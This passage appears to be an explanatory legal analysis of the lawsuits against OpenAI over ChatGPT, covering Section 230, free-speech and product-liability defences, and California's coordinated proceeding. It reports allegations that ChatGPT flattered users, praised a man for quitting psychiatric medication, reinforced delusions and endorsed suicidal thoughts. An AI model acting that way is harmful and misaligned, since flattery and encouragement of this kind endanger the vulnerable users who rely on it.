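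Plaintiffs reply that ChatGPT's answers are OpenAI's own content because its model writes them. OpenAI could respond that the model draws on other people's text and responds to the user's prompt. That argument is strongest when ChatGPT repeats a drug label almost word for word. It is weak for a sentence such as "You're right to trust yourself", which ChatGPT itself wrote for one person. In a nonbinding remark at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect AI-generated text.

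Social media companies have already lost a related argument in California. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a state judge refused to let Section 230 end suits over young users' mental health and sent three of them toward trial. That ruling does not bind the judge in the ChatGPT cases. But OpenAI's claim to protection looks weaker than the social media companies', because they mostly display what other people post, while ChatGPT generates its own answers.

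OpenAI could also argue, as Character.AI did, that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. That defense would be most useful against the licensing claim, because California would be penalizing OpenAI for words. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection, but it also said that states may regulate professional conduct even when it involves speech. Rosenthal's lawyers would call a personal recommendation about a dose professional conduct, while OpenAI would call it information.

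The federal judge provisionally rejected Character.AI's argument in 2025, declining at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Character.AI agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

### Whether ChatGPT is a product, and what OpenAI could foresee

OpenAI says in its filings that ChatGPT is a software-based service, not a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Strict liability applies to products, so if a court agreed with OpenAI, plaintiffs would have to prove that the company was careless. The plaintiffs' lawyers reply that OpenAI designed ChatGPT and distributed it to the public as a finished item, much as a manufacturer would. Rosenthal's licensing claim does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

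In a federal suit in Florida over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defense would not fit Rosenthal's case well, because he says he was the person harmed and that he told ChatGPT about the medication himself.

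Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state one. Seeborg refused in April 2026 and wrote that OpenAI had misstated the law on when federal courts should defer to state proceedings, according to Courthouse News. He did not rule on OpenAI's defenses to the claims themselves.

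Daily Journal reports that Seeborg said a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. In the Rosenthal case, OpenAI could likewise argue that knowing about suicide risk is different from knowing that ChatGPT might praise someone for quitting a psychiatric drug. But the BBC reported such a reply in April 2025, and OpenAI declined to comment on it. Rosenthal's lawyers could use that report to argue that OpenAI knew of the danger before he started using ChatGPT in June.

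### The coordinated proceeding

California can place similar suits from different courts before one judge in a coordinated proceeding. The judge manages the exchange of evidence and rules on shared legal questions, but each plaintiff still has to prove what happened in his or her own case. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) of 3 February joined 12 suits:

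| County where the suit began | Suits |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Fox, Shamblin, Madden, Brooks, Gray |
| San Francisco | Lacey, Enneking, Irwin, Raine, First County Bank |
| San Diego | DeCruise |
| Alameda | Jacquez |

Seven of these plaintiffs or families asked for coordination, and OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and First County Bank, which represents Suzanne Adams' estate, opposed it. The Raines had sued first and had reason to fear delay. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request and paused all 12 suits until a permanent judge took over. During the pause, the parties could not file motions over evidence or further challenges to the complaints.

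Coordination helps both sides. Plaintiffs can share the cost of obtaining OpenAI's internal records, and OpenAI avoids producing the same records and arguing the same motions a dozen times. Coordination also raises the stakes of each shared ruling. If the judge decided that Section 230 covers ChatGPT's answers, that could damage every case at once.

Judge Ethan Schulman now presides. On 4 August he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs of four co-lead lawyers, one liaison and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned the lawyers to work together without undue delay and said he would restructure the team if they did not. MLex names OpenAI and Microsoft as the defendants. No decision in this proceeding on Section 230, causation or the terms of use had surfaced by early December.

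In separate government action, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and many of their claims resemble those they had recently settled with Meta, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission also confirmed that month that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the inquiry covers safety incidents.

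### Whether Rosenthal's suit belongs with the others

No one has reported whether Rosenthal's suit has joined the coordinated proceeding. In February, OpenAI wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more mental health cases and that it expected the court to add them. OpenAI was writing about a group of cases, eight months before Rosenthal sued.

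New suits do not join the coordinated proceeding automatically. Before the hearing on 30 January, the lawyers seeking coordination emailed the court a spreadsheet that listed a further case, brought by Taylor Rose Knowlton. Murphy left that case out because he had received no information that the lawyers had given proper notice, and he said they could raise it with the permanent judge.

There is a good argument for adding Rosenthal's case to the existing ones. His allegations about dependence, constant praise and design for engagement overlap with theirs, and Irwin also spent weeks in psychiatric care in 2025. The evidence from inside OpenAI would be much the same.

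The argument against coordinating Rosenthal's case with the others is that his central complaint concerns medication. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the coordinated plaintiffs mainly allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or gave information about self-harm. Irwin's claims cover product liability, negligence and unfair competition, but not a separate claim of unlicensed practice. The coordinated suits also concern GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, while Rosenthal may have used GPT-5.

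Joining would give him access to shared evidence but less control over the pace of his case, and he might wait a long time for a trial. Staying out would let his lawyers focus on the licensing claim, but they would have to gather evidence about OpenAI's design decisions largely by themselves.
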